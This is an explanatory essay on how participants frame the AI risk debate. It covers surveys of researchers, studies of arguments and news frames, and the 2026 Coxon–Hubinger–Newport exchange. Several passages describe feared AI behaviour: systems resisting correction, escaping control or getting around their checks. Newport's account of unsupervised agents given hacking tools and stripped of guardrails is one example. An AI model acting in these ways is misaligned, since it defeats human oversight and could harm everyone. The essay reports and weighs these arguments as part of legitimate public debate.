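# Rhetoric in the public debate over AI risk

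## The dispute over AI risk and the places where it is argued

The public debate over AI risk is about how much harm artificial intelligence may do, how soon, and what governments and companies should do about it. Researchers, company executives, politicians, journalists and bloggers take part. Some think AI could cause human extinction, while others consider that idea a fantasy or a distraction from harm AI already does.

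Participants rely on rhetoric as well as evidence. Rhetoric here means the ways a speaker tries to persuade an audience, such as word choice, vivid comparisons, appeals to authority and questions about an opponent's motives. Both sound and bad arguments can use rhetorical devices, although people often use the word "rhetoric" as an insult. To tell whether an argument is sound, a reader needs to know what the two sides disagree about apart from the rhetoric.

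### The main positions

Those who give the gravest warnings hold that AI may escape human control and destroy humanity. They call this an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In outline, they argue that companies are trying to build systems that surpass people at most intellectual work, including building better AI, and that nobody has a reliable method for giving such a system exactly the goals its makers intend. They say a system with other goals, and more ability than its overseers, could resist correction, and humanity might not get a second attempt. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the inventors of modern deep learning, hold this view. So does Paul Christiano, who left the AI company OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit that studies how to align AI with human intentions. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI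 pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

Another group holds that the most important harms are those AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, misinformation, job loss and privacy violations. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender are well-known proponents of this view. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) give an academic version of it, objecting that the field of AI safety has put speculative, long-term dangers ahead of immediate ones that affect people unequally. They want policymakers to start with risks that already trouble the public.

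The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology". They think it may change a great deal, as electricity did, but will spread through the economy slowly enough for firms, courts and regulators to adapt. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, reaches a similar conclusion on more technical grounds. He argues that capable systems will arrive gradually and that engineers will make them safe step by step.

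Finally, some people think that slowing down is the greater danger. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in a 2023 manifesto that delay causes deaths that AI could have prevented. Andreessen is an accelerationist, someone who thinks AI should advance as fast as possible with few restrictions. President Donald Trump opposes a slowdown because he is concerned that China would gain an advantage, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. A person can accept the argument about China without being an accelerationist.

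These positions overlap more than their holders' quarrels suggest. A person can fear extinction and also want action on biased hiring software, and many people who build AI expect great benefits from it and also want to be able to slow its development. The labels used in the debate make this overlap harder to see. "Doomer" is a mostly hostile name for people who think AI may destroy humanity, and "boomer" is sometimes used as its opposite.

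Another term from the same slang, p(doom), means a person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term is less exact than its notation suggests. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe in general. The time frame also varies. Some people give a figure for this century, whereas Christiano once put the odds at 50/50 for the period shortly after AI reaches human level. Two people's figures may therefore differ because they are estimating different things.

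### How far researchers disagree

The three winners of the 2018 Turing Award disagree widely about AI risk despite having the same expertise. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI and has put the chance that it destroys humanity at between 10% and 50%. Bengio turned to public advocacy in the same year. LeCun, who now runs an AI company, is not worried. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), while LeCun puts it at effectively zero.

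Surveys are a better guide to a profession's views than statements by its famous members. The longest-running series comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, covers people who had published at leading AI venues. The blogger Scott Alexander summarised its results in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), a defence of those who warn about AI risk. According to his summary, over half of the respondents give at least a 10% chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 72% want more priority for AI safety research. Alexander guesses that the numbers would be higher today, which is plausible after two years of rapid progress.

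Critics have attacked the survey's design. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the 2023 wave and calls the others very similar. The team wrote to every researcher from six conferences and journals whose address it could find, around 20,000 people. The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The team paid people to take part, and about 15% did, or 2,778 people. To test whether wording affects answers, the team randomly assigned each respondent one of several versions of a question.

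The wording of the question affected answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 results for three versions of the extinction question. The median answer was 5% for the version about "future AI advances" in general, and also for the version limited to the next 100 years. It was 10% for the version about extinction caused by human inability to control advanced AI. This is odd, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Perhaps the mention of control brought a specific scenario to mind. Depending on the version, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave answers above 10%, so the "over half" in the 2024 wave need not mark a large rise.

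Answers to the general question were also skewed, with a median of 5% but a mean of 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% on an adapted version of that question, answered by the audience of a Harvard event on the subject before anyone had spoken, but people who choose to attend such an event are not typical.

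Some researchers probably chose to take the AI Impacts survey because they were worried about AI, but they do not explain the result. Respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had the same median, 5%. This is a good answer to the charge that activists filled the sample, though it does not show what the 85% who did not respond think.

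O'Donovan and colleagues object more fundamentally that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and leaves no room for other ideas of what the risk is. In their own survey, in June and July 2024, they asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Among 4,260 researchers, only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse, 9% misinformation and 7% jobs. On a separate question, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks.

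This survey has weaknesses too. Only 7.6% of the people invited started the questionnaire, and about 4% ended up in the analysis, which is why O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6% and AI Impacts gives 4%. The coding also lowers the headline number somewhat by putting answers about "alignment and control", another 4%, in a separate category.

The two results are compatible, because one survey measured how likely researchers think a catastrophe is and the other measured what is most on their minds. A researcher can think extinction has a one-in-twenty chance and still worry most about fake news, which is certain and already here. Anyone who quotes only one of the surveys to prove that experts are terrified, or that they are calm, is being selective. Opinion on policy may also have changed since 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*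 (Sandle, 2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

### Where the arguments part

Surveys record what people conclude about AI risk, while *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines why they reach those conclusions. The study, first posted in December 2025 and since revised, draws on the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews with scientists, executives and writers. It covers 493 episodes from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models independently broke each guest's statements about AI risk into conclusions and the premises behind them, and a third model compared the two versions and produced a final version. The method sorts premises into five types: definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal claims and evaluations (judgments about what is desirable).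 It also adds unstated premises that a speaker's argument needs.

The team then paired every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. Of the 9,182 pairs, 82% had incompatible conclusions. For those pairs, the team used the models to look for root disagreements, the ones that would remain even if all the others were settled. Types of premise did not cause disagreement in proportion to how often speakers use them, as they would if the sides disagreed at random.

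| Type of premise | Share of premises (existential risk) | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluations | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The small remainder concerns definitions. Two-thirds of the root disagreements are therefore about how AI works or what will happen, and relatively few are about morality. The disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy is typical. Both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a world with many well-behaved AI systems could recover from a catastrophic failure.

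Koçak and colleagues sum up the split as design versus emergence. Optimists tend to see AI as an artefact whose behaviour its makers can anticipate and control. They argue that AI will lack the drives that would make it dangerous, because people design it and evolution does not. Pessimists see a complex process whose abilities and failures go beyond what people can foresee. Their most common story is of a superintelligence whose goals have no place for humans.

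Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, so the models seem to have extracted arguments accurately. The label "design versus emergence" is less certain, because the researchers matched the two sides' arguments by hand, using their own understanding of them. The transcripts also come from a single programme, where hours of friendly conversation give guests room to explain mechanisms. The same people may argue quite differently in a short post. Still, the study gives a baseline. If the dispute is mostly about causes and forecasts, one can ask whether any given rhetorical device is relevant to either.

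Some rhetorical devices in the debate over AI risk, unlike the label "doomer", contain a claim that a critic can examine separately from the image. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. His claim is that lasting safety would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more. LeCun says that a personal AI assistant will block manipulative AI the way a spam filter blocks junk mail. That works only if the assistant is at least as clever as the attacker.

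### The venues

People make the same argument differently depending on where it appears. Long-form blogs and newsletters, such as Alexander's Astral Codex Ten, give writers room for thousands of words and supporting documents. Alexander cited a 62-page debate from 2013 to show that the head of the AI company Anthropic had worried about AI long before founding the company. Most readers of these blogs and newsletters already follow the subject, and many work in the technology industry.

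LessWrong, a discussion forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, draws a narrower and more specialised audience of AI safety researchers and people interested in the study of reasoning. Many of the standard arguments about existential risk took shape there, in long posts and comment threads. These arguments do not necessarily reach the people who build AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* cites earlier work which found that machine-learning researchers prefer technical material by others in their field to philosophical essays. Its own survey found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety.

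On X, formerly Twitter, these specialists meet journalists, investors and politicians, and a short post can reach far beyond them. A post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had 24.1 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced it about two days later. A view means only that the post appeared on a screen, so the figure does not show how many people read it to the end. Podcasts reach a general audience that may listen for hours but hears mostly one guest at a time and seldom a direct reply.

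Open letters are written for reporters and officials, and they leave out detail so that more people will sign. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* (2023) is a single sentence calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no argument, and its force comes from who signed it. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, is longer and more specific. It calls for the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development deliberately. John Schulman gave as one reason for signing that the statement helps to establish "common knowledge", meaning that people who privately share a concern learn that others share it too.

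Newspapers, news sites and wire services reach the widest public, including people who never look for news about AI. They also have the least space, especially in headlines. The headline of Chivers's report was about human extinction, although the words it quoted from Christiano were about loss of control, which does not necessarily lead to extinction.

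## How frames define the problem and favour a remedy

A frame is a description of an issue that stresses some aspects over others and so favours certain causes, judgements and remedies. A writer who puts "extinction" in a headline above a quotation about loss of control is choosing a frame. Every discussion of AI risk uses one, because any description short enough to read leaves something out. Calling a warning or a dismissal a frame is therefore not a criticism. A critic has to show that the speaker left out something that would change the audience's mind, or recommended a remedy that does not follow from the cause.

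### What framing is

In a widely used definition, the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993) wrote in *Framing* that to frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality" and make them more noticeable or memorable, so as to promote a particular view of the problem, its cause, its moral character and its treatment. His example is American news about foreign affairs during the cold war. Reporters picked out certain events abroad, such as civil wars, as problems, traced these wars to communist rebels, condemned the rebels for atheistic aggression, and presented American support for the other side as the solution. Each step made the next easier to accept, so an audience that already thought of a civil war as communist aggression was unlikely to ask whether land reform might end it.

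The same steps apply to AI, and two speakers can follow them to different remedies without misreporting anything. Suppose a company's hiring software rejects qualified applicants from a minority group. A critic may call the rejections the problem, trace them to the records of past discrimination from which the software learned, blame the employer for buying the software without testing it, and propose compulsory audits. Another speaker may start from the same software but call the cost of audits to small firms the problem, blame legislators, and propose fewer rules.

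Researchers distinguish this kind of framing, called emphasis framing, from rewording the same facts. Entman's example of rewording is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. With this wording, 72% chose the first programme. Only 22% chose it when the researchers described its outcome as 400 deaths. An equivalent for AI would be to describe the same estimate as either a 5% chance of extinction or a 95% chance of survival.

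In emphasis framing, the speaker chooses which considerations to bring up. Entman cites surveys in which most people supported the rights of people with AIDS if the question stressed civil liberties, and mandatory testing if it stressed public health. Someone whose choice changes when "200 saved" out of 600 is reworded as "400 dead" has made a mistake, because the facts are identical. But a reminder about public health may change someone's mind by making them think of something relevant.

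The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman, in their 2007 review *Framing Theory*, explain the effect with a simple model. A person's attitude is the sum of several evaluations, each multiplied by a weight:

attitude = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + …

A person's overall attitude is the sum of v × w, where v is how good or bad the thing seems in one respect and w is how much that respect counts at the moment. For example, a voter might rate fast AI development at +4 for its medical benefits and −6 for its dangers (the numbers are invented). If benefits have a weight of 0.7 and dangers 0.3, the total is +1.0 and the voter is mildly in favour. A speech about danger might change the weights to 0.4 and 0.6. The total would then be −2.0 and the voter would be opposed, although their ratings of the benefits and dangers had not changed.

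Emphasis can also mislead, as the higher estimates for the AI Impacts question about loss of control suggest. However, *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020), a meta-analysis of political framing experiments, found that framing has only limited effects. Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone, because readers bring their own ideas to the text.

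### The frames in use

Much of the public argument about AI uses six frames. The table gives a typical version of each. It shows Entman's moral judgement by naming the party that the speaker holds responsible.

| Frame | Problem | Cause | Responsible party | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | AI could kill everyone or take control permanently | Nobody can reliably set the goals of a system more capable than people | Companies that race to build such systems | Slow or stop the most advanced development; solve alignment first |
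| Social and ethical harm | Discrimination, misinformation, job loss, loss of privacy | Biased data, careless use, concentrated corporate power | Firms that build and deploy AI | Regulate systems already in use |
| Innovation | People lose the benefits of AI | Alarm and premature rules | Regulators and those who alarm them | Few restrictions |
| Race with China | A rival state gains the advantage | Slow American development; the spread of Chinese systems | The Chinese government, and Americans who would slow down | Build faster; keep Chinese systems out |
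| Ordinary technology | Accidents and misuse of particular products | Bad design and poor oversight | Makers, users and regulators of each product | Standards, liability and gradual adaptation |
| Science fiction or religion | People mistake a fantasy for a forecast | Films, sales talk, faith in superintelligence | Companies, the media and believers | Ignore the prophecy and examine real products |

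Speakers who share a frame can still disagree about the cause. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad routes to catastrophe, one in which people turn powerful AI into a weapon and one in which they lose control of it. Keeping dangerous models from the public might prevent the first, but it would do little about the second if the system escapes from the laboratory that built it.

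People who use the social-harm frame often criticise the extinction frame as well. *Cutting Through the AI Hype*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, argues that attention to the most extreme long-term consequences, good and bad, hides smaller problems that affect people now. This is partly a claim about how attention works, which needs its own evidence.

Those who favour innovation may treat worry about AI as what needs explaining. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts fear of AI among a series of moral panics about new technology and argues that AI regulation threatens free expression. Calling the worry a panic does not refute it, since people have also panicked about real dangers. The comparison with past panics becomes relevant if its author shows that AI resembles the earlier technologies that proved harmless.

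The China frame covers foreign influence as well as the AI race. Speakers at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington (FDD, 2026) described chatbots that repeat Kremlin-aligned views and the spread of Chinese-built models in the United States as a growing danger to American security. In this version the harm is propaganda, which building American AI faster would not necessarily reduce. Politicians who move from one version to the other can use evidence about foreign influence to argue against a slowdown.

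David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, has reversed the social-harm frame by blaming biased AI on the laws that others propose to prevent it. Improve the News' *David Sacks Says AI Threat is 'Orwellian' Not Existential*, which sets partisan accounts side by side, gives the Republican view that state laws against algorithmic discrimination force companies to censor and distort what their models produce. The remedy in this account is open-source AI and a single federal standard.

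The science-fiction frame differs from the rest because people use it mainly to talk about other people's frames. Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) summarises Emily Bender's view that current tools have little in common with the thinking, feeling machines of fiction. Bender jokes that when companies say "AI" they mean "venture capitalists, please give us money". Comparing a claim to science fiction is useful when it exposes an assumption taken from films, such as that a machine must hate people to harm them, but resemblance to a film is not evidence that something cannot happen. Likewise, comparing a belief to religion may explain why someone finds it attractive, but a prediction held with religious fervour can still be right.

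### One warning in two frames

An exchange in September 2026 shows how much a critic can change by redescribing a danger. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, accused it and OpenAI of racing to superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Coxon also said AI developers "earnestly believe" their work may kill everyone before the decade is out. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. Hubinger put the chance above 10% within the next decade, wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, and admitted that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Fortune (2026) reported that Hubinger also admitted the company was not clearly on track to find one.

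Hubinger's post covers three of Entman's four elements. The problem is the death of all humans, the cause is that nobody has a plan for aligning superintelligence, and the judgement of Anthropic is fairly kind. The post proposes no remedy, which Entman's account allows, and readers can supply different ones. One may want governments to pay for more alignment research, another may want companies to stop until they have a plan, and a third may want Anthropic to win the race because it at least admits the danger. Coxon's talk of racing and gambling points much more clearly towards stopping. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the question that reached lawmakers and the public was why anyone was racing towards a technology that its own builders feared.

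News editors made further selections. The CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) kept the probability and the deaths but left out the lack of a plan, which explains why Hubinger was worried. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reported that Hubinger considered current risks low. Maxwell also made the danger conditional on a lack of "proper safeguards", words that do not appear in the post. That condition makes adding safeguards the obvious remedy, whereas readers of the post learn that the person in charge of the research does not yet know what adequate safeguards would be.

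The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport replied the day after Coxon resigned, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He argued that Hubinger was not really talking about AI in general, and that the danger lay in one type of agent built on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. Such an agent is an ordinary program that runs in a loop. It sends the language model a description of its goal and the current situation, and the model returns a next step. The program carries out that step, updates its record of the situation, and starts again.

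Millions of programmers use agents like this to write and correct code, and Newport does not find those alarming. He worries about agents whose makers give them tools and information for hacking, remove the guardrails that would make the language model refuse dangerous requests, and put few or no checks on what the program may do. The makers also let these agents run for long periods, sometimes days, without supervision and with instructions never to give up. He calls these "long-horizon, dangerously equipped unsupervised LLM-powered agents", and says that companies should stop racing to make them stronger.

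Newport's description is more specific than "AI", which covers translation software and medical imaging as well as autonomous hackers. A reader who hears that "AI" may kill everyone cannot tell what to be afraid of. Newport's description includes things that an inspector could check, such as which tools an agent has and whether anyone is watching it. It also makes clear that people chose each of the four properties, so if an unsupervised agent with hacking tools causes damage, its makers cannot easily blame technological progress in general.

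But Newport's redescription changes the subject as well as narrowing it. Hubinger wrote about superintelligence, which does not yet exist, and by Maxwell's account regarded present systems as low-risk. Newport wrote about a class of agents that companies were already building, and only guessed that Hubinger "likely" meant the same class. Coxon also posted about future AI, warning, according to PBS, that it would soon consist of "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and could acquire real power and resources.

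Newport needs at least two assumptions to get from the future danger to the present one. The first is that agents built on language models cannot become superintelligent by themselves, because their abilities are too uneven and limited. Newport presents this forecast about capability as a belief shared by many computer scientists outside Silicon Valley and does not argue for it in the essay. Newport mentions that OpenAI scanned tens of millions of records of coding agents at work and found no high-severity incidents. That is good evidence about the agents in the sample but much weaker evidence about more capable successors.

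The second assumption is that the dangerous properties will remain separate from the useful ones. Newport thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI could stop work on the dangerous class with almost no loss of revenue. This may be true of agents with hacking tools and no guardrails. It is less plausible for long unsupervised runs, since a customer who wants an agent to do several days' work does not want to watch it the whole time. The extinction frame also rests on the fear that a capable enough system could get around its checks. If so, an agent with every guardrail in place might still be dangerous, and a ban on unguarded agents would come too late or cover too few agents.

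Newport's frame is narrower than Hubinger's but at least as harsh. Newport compares the work to mounting Gatling guns on horses and letting them loose in Times Square, and attributes the companies' choices to a faith in technological salvation whose followers hope to summon a "digital deity". Some of the anger depends on words Newport added. The essay's title turns a warning into a threat. Newport also claims that Anthropic's staff declared they had no interest in stopping, and that the companies explicitly describe their tools as weapons, but none of the posts quoted in the essay contains either statement.

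Hubinger's wording suggests that a remedy must deal with superintelligence, either by solving alignment or by delaying superintelligence until alignment is solved. Newport's suggests a ban on unsupervised agents with certain combinations of tools and permissions, and the essay ends with a boycott and possible action by Congress. A government could adopt both remedies. Newport grants that agents need not be superintelligent to do enormous harm, so the narrow ban makes sense even to someone who expects no catastrophe. People who do expect one could support the ban as a first step, but would not think it solved the problem.

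### Which frames people meet

Single exchanges cannot show how common a frame is, but counts of news coverage suggest that extinction was a minority theme before the events of 2026. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) categorised the risks in news articles from six world regions. The share for existential threats was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at only 9%.

Many articles convey danger without defining a clear problem. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) used FrameNet, a database that links words to the kinds of situation they describe, to compare coverage before and after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Language of danger and warning became more common. Words that describe a situation as risky, which need not specify what is in danger, increased more than words that describe something as being at risk. The researchers also noticed more references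 to "AI risks" without explanation. Such articles leave readers with some alarm but no cause to examine or remedy to judge, and readers can interpret that alarm through whichever frame they meet next.

Politicians do not necessarily follow the press coverage. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026) complained that AI's opportunities, not its risks, were driving many political decisions in 2025 and 2026. Amodei runs Anthropic and wants more attention to risk, but his remark suggests that governments can adopt an innovation frame even while the press talks of danger.

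Outlets also differ over whom to blame. *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech* (Hansen, 2026) examines how Fox News has discussed AI risk since ChatGPT appeared, using a form of discourse analysis designed for the study. Hansen found that Fox presented AI risk mainly as a danger from China, as an attempt by the political left to impose its ideology, and as something for individuals to protect themselves against. Hansen calls this combination a "red-techno scare", a modern form of anti-communism, and argues that it narrows the range of government responses that viewers regard as legitimate. For example, if individuals are responsible for protecting themselves, new rules for companies seem unnecessary.

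The label is more debatable than the themes. Hansen writes from an openly normative position, and a study of one broadcaster cannot establish what is peculiar to it. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found a statistical association between American outlets' political leaning and the types of risk they reported. Right-wing outlets reported fears that government would "make AI woke" or use it to remove conservative opinion from the internet. However, CaMP Anthropology's *American Paranoia* (2024) found the same paranoid style of writing about AI in Fox News and *The New York Times*. Both findings can be true if outlets share a fearful tone but disagree about who is to blame.

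Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, combined interviews with an analysis of 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and about 1.4 million posts by verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023. A program mapped words so that those with similar uses lay close together, and then looked for clusters. One cluster from Twitter, which the researchers labelled existential risk, contained both hopeful and fearful words, including "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out". People combine such clusters in different ways. An entrepreneur may link computer chips to a new industrial revolution, while a critic links them to fear.

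The team used the clusters to guide 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, with 13 people taking part both times. From these and the texts, Anthis and colleagues identified three debates in which frames compete:

- whether people build AI from the top down, by giving it expert rules, or let abilities emerge from data and computing power
- whether an AI system is a tool or something closer to a coworker
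- whether to slow AI down or speed it up

The first resembles the split between design and emergence in the podcast study by Koçak and colleagues. Because the methods were so different, the resemblance gives some support to both. On the third, the professionals tended to stress either the moral benefits or the moral risks, rarely both. One, called Sergio in the study, said of words like "catastrophic", "I switch off completely".

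The professionals most often blamed the data when asked who was responsible for harm such as bias. Blaming the data leaves out the people who chose it, and favours a technical fix over a change in who may deploy the system. Some of the developers rejected this answer and said their own profession should accept responsibility.

Anthis and colleagues also describe how a warning can lose its remedy as it spreads. Someone may argue that superintelligence is coming and governments should therefore regulate the industry strictly. If listeners remember only that superintelligence is coming, investors may take that as a reason to hurry. As an example, the researchers cite Sam Altman, who wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most persistent advocates of slowing down, had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. The mechanism is plausible, but a single remark by a rival is weak evidence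 for it, and the researchers say they did not measure whether frames change the course of AI development. One person coded all the interviews, and the interviewees came from public LinkedIn lists of people attending AI events, so the study is better for identifying frames than for showing how common they are.

Academic writing about existential risk also has omissions. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed the background assumptions of 81 peer-reviewed papers. They searched Scopus and Web of Science in September 2024 and found 233 results. They removed 45 duplicates, cut the list to 110 after reading abstracts, and dropped 29 more after closer reading. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper in the final sample.

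The reviewers found that many papers define AI by comparing it with humans, and that a considerable share connect loss of control with consciousness, sentience or autonomy, often without explaining how a machine would acquire them. Estimates of dates and probabilities were very common. The reviewers argue that such numbers make a speculative future seem measurable, and that stories of a sudden leap in ability suggest there is little time to act. Almost no paper discussed the chips, money, infrastructure and politics on which advanced AI depends. This omission matters most for remedies, because an author who treats AI as an independent agent will tend to look for a way to control it, while one who describes the data centres and their owners also identifies something a government can regulate.

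Bareis and colleagues go further than their evidence supports when they call the existential scenarios "wishful worries" that policymakers need not put first. A paper can omit chip supply and still be right about what a powerful system would do. The argument about control also does not require AI to be conscious, and one of the reviewed authors defines dangerous AI by abilities such as planning, persuasion and hacking. The search also left out the blogs and forums where people developed much of the argument.

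The reviewers also have a frame, in which the problem is harm that is already happening and large technology companies are responsible. This frame leads them to group very different people together. For example, they credit Marc Andreessen with helping to move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policy, although he campaigns against slowing AI down. Still, their questions about who owns the infrastructure and what an argument takes for granted are worth asking of any frame in the table, including their own.

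## The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Many people who campaign against the harm AI already does believe that warnings about extinction make their work harder. They argue that reporters, officials and donors have limited time and money, and cannot spend the same hour or dollar on both a hypothetical catastrophe and someone a biased program has just rejected for a job. This is a claim about cause and effect, so evidence can support or undermine it. Both sides at first mostly asserted their views, but researchers have since begun to test the claim.

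### The argument as critics make it

The worry is older than ChatGPT. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study from 2022, one humanities scholar said that stories about runaway AI are easy to talk about because they are vivid, but that this does not mean "that's actually where the greatest risk lies". The worry became common in 2023, after the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

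The letter calling for an AI pause cited a paper by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected that the harms of AI are "real and present" and come from the people and companies that deploy automated systems. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes a passage in which they agree with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but complain that its hype "steers the discourse" towards imagined digital minds.

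In June 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) summarise its two main reasons in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. One is that doomsday talk encourages nations to race each other, which brings technology companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. The other is that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. The philosopher David Thorstad argued in a 2024 blog post that political leaders also use existential risk to distract from their failure to deal with present problems. Gebru has gone further and accused people with money in AI of using the talk as a diversion.

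Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, said in an April 2024 interview that putting all the focus on existential threats "takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". In the same answer, Mitchell called the idea that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, likewise asked people to turn to today's problems and to recognise science fiction "dressed up as science".

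The claim that talk of extinction is a distraction depends largely on the judgement that extinction is not a serious possibility. A person who thinks it is a serious possibility will not regard attention to it as wasted. The philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly made a related objection in *Nature and the machines*, a reply to the editorial, which they criticised for ignoring what would follow if its dismissal of the risk turned out to be wrong. The word "distraction" can therefore hide a disagreement about how likely extinction is. Using the word does not settle that disagreement, because a warning can take attention from other problems and still be correct.

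A milder version of the argument can accept that extinction is a serious risk but objects to how much attention it gets. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but rejects a sole focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. Its *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) objects that extreme positions on AGI receive "outsized attention" while capable models already need governing. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance could agree, and so could some of the people who issue warnings. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) argued for discussing present harms as well.

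### Four alleged effects

Swoboda and colleagues tried to turn the popular argument into explicit premises. One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the argument failing. Readers can still judge the reasoning for themselves, because the paper lays it out.

In their reconstruction, the first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

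- it increases hype about AI and investment in it
- technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation
- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks
- political leaders focus their legislative proposals on possible future developments

The second premise is that if talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI causes today. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so a critic has to reject at least one. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

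Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the increase. They think it more likely that ChatGPT increased both investment and fear. They add that new money could pay for work on both present and future problems.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that executives are prominent in the debate, but note that academics, politicians and others also signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Executives in the tobacco and energy industries also dominated policy debates, mostly by playing down risks. Swoboda and colleagues concede that lobbying for self-regulation can distract from present harms, but attribute it to ordinary business behaviour.

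They find little evidence for the third effect. In February 2024 Google's head, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. This suggests that companies worry about present harms when those harms damage their brand. Frightening people about the future would also be a risky way to avoid regulation, because frightened voters may demand more of it.

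In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses.

The reply is strongest when it points out that critics who saw extinction talk and investment rise together had not shown that one caused the other. But there may still have been an effect, and several of the counterexamples are single cases. For example, Pichai's embarrassment over some pictures is weak evidence of what Google's lobbyists tell legislators.

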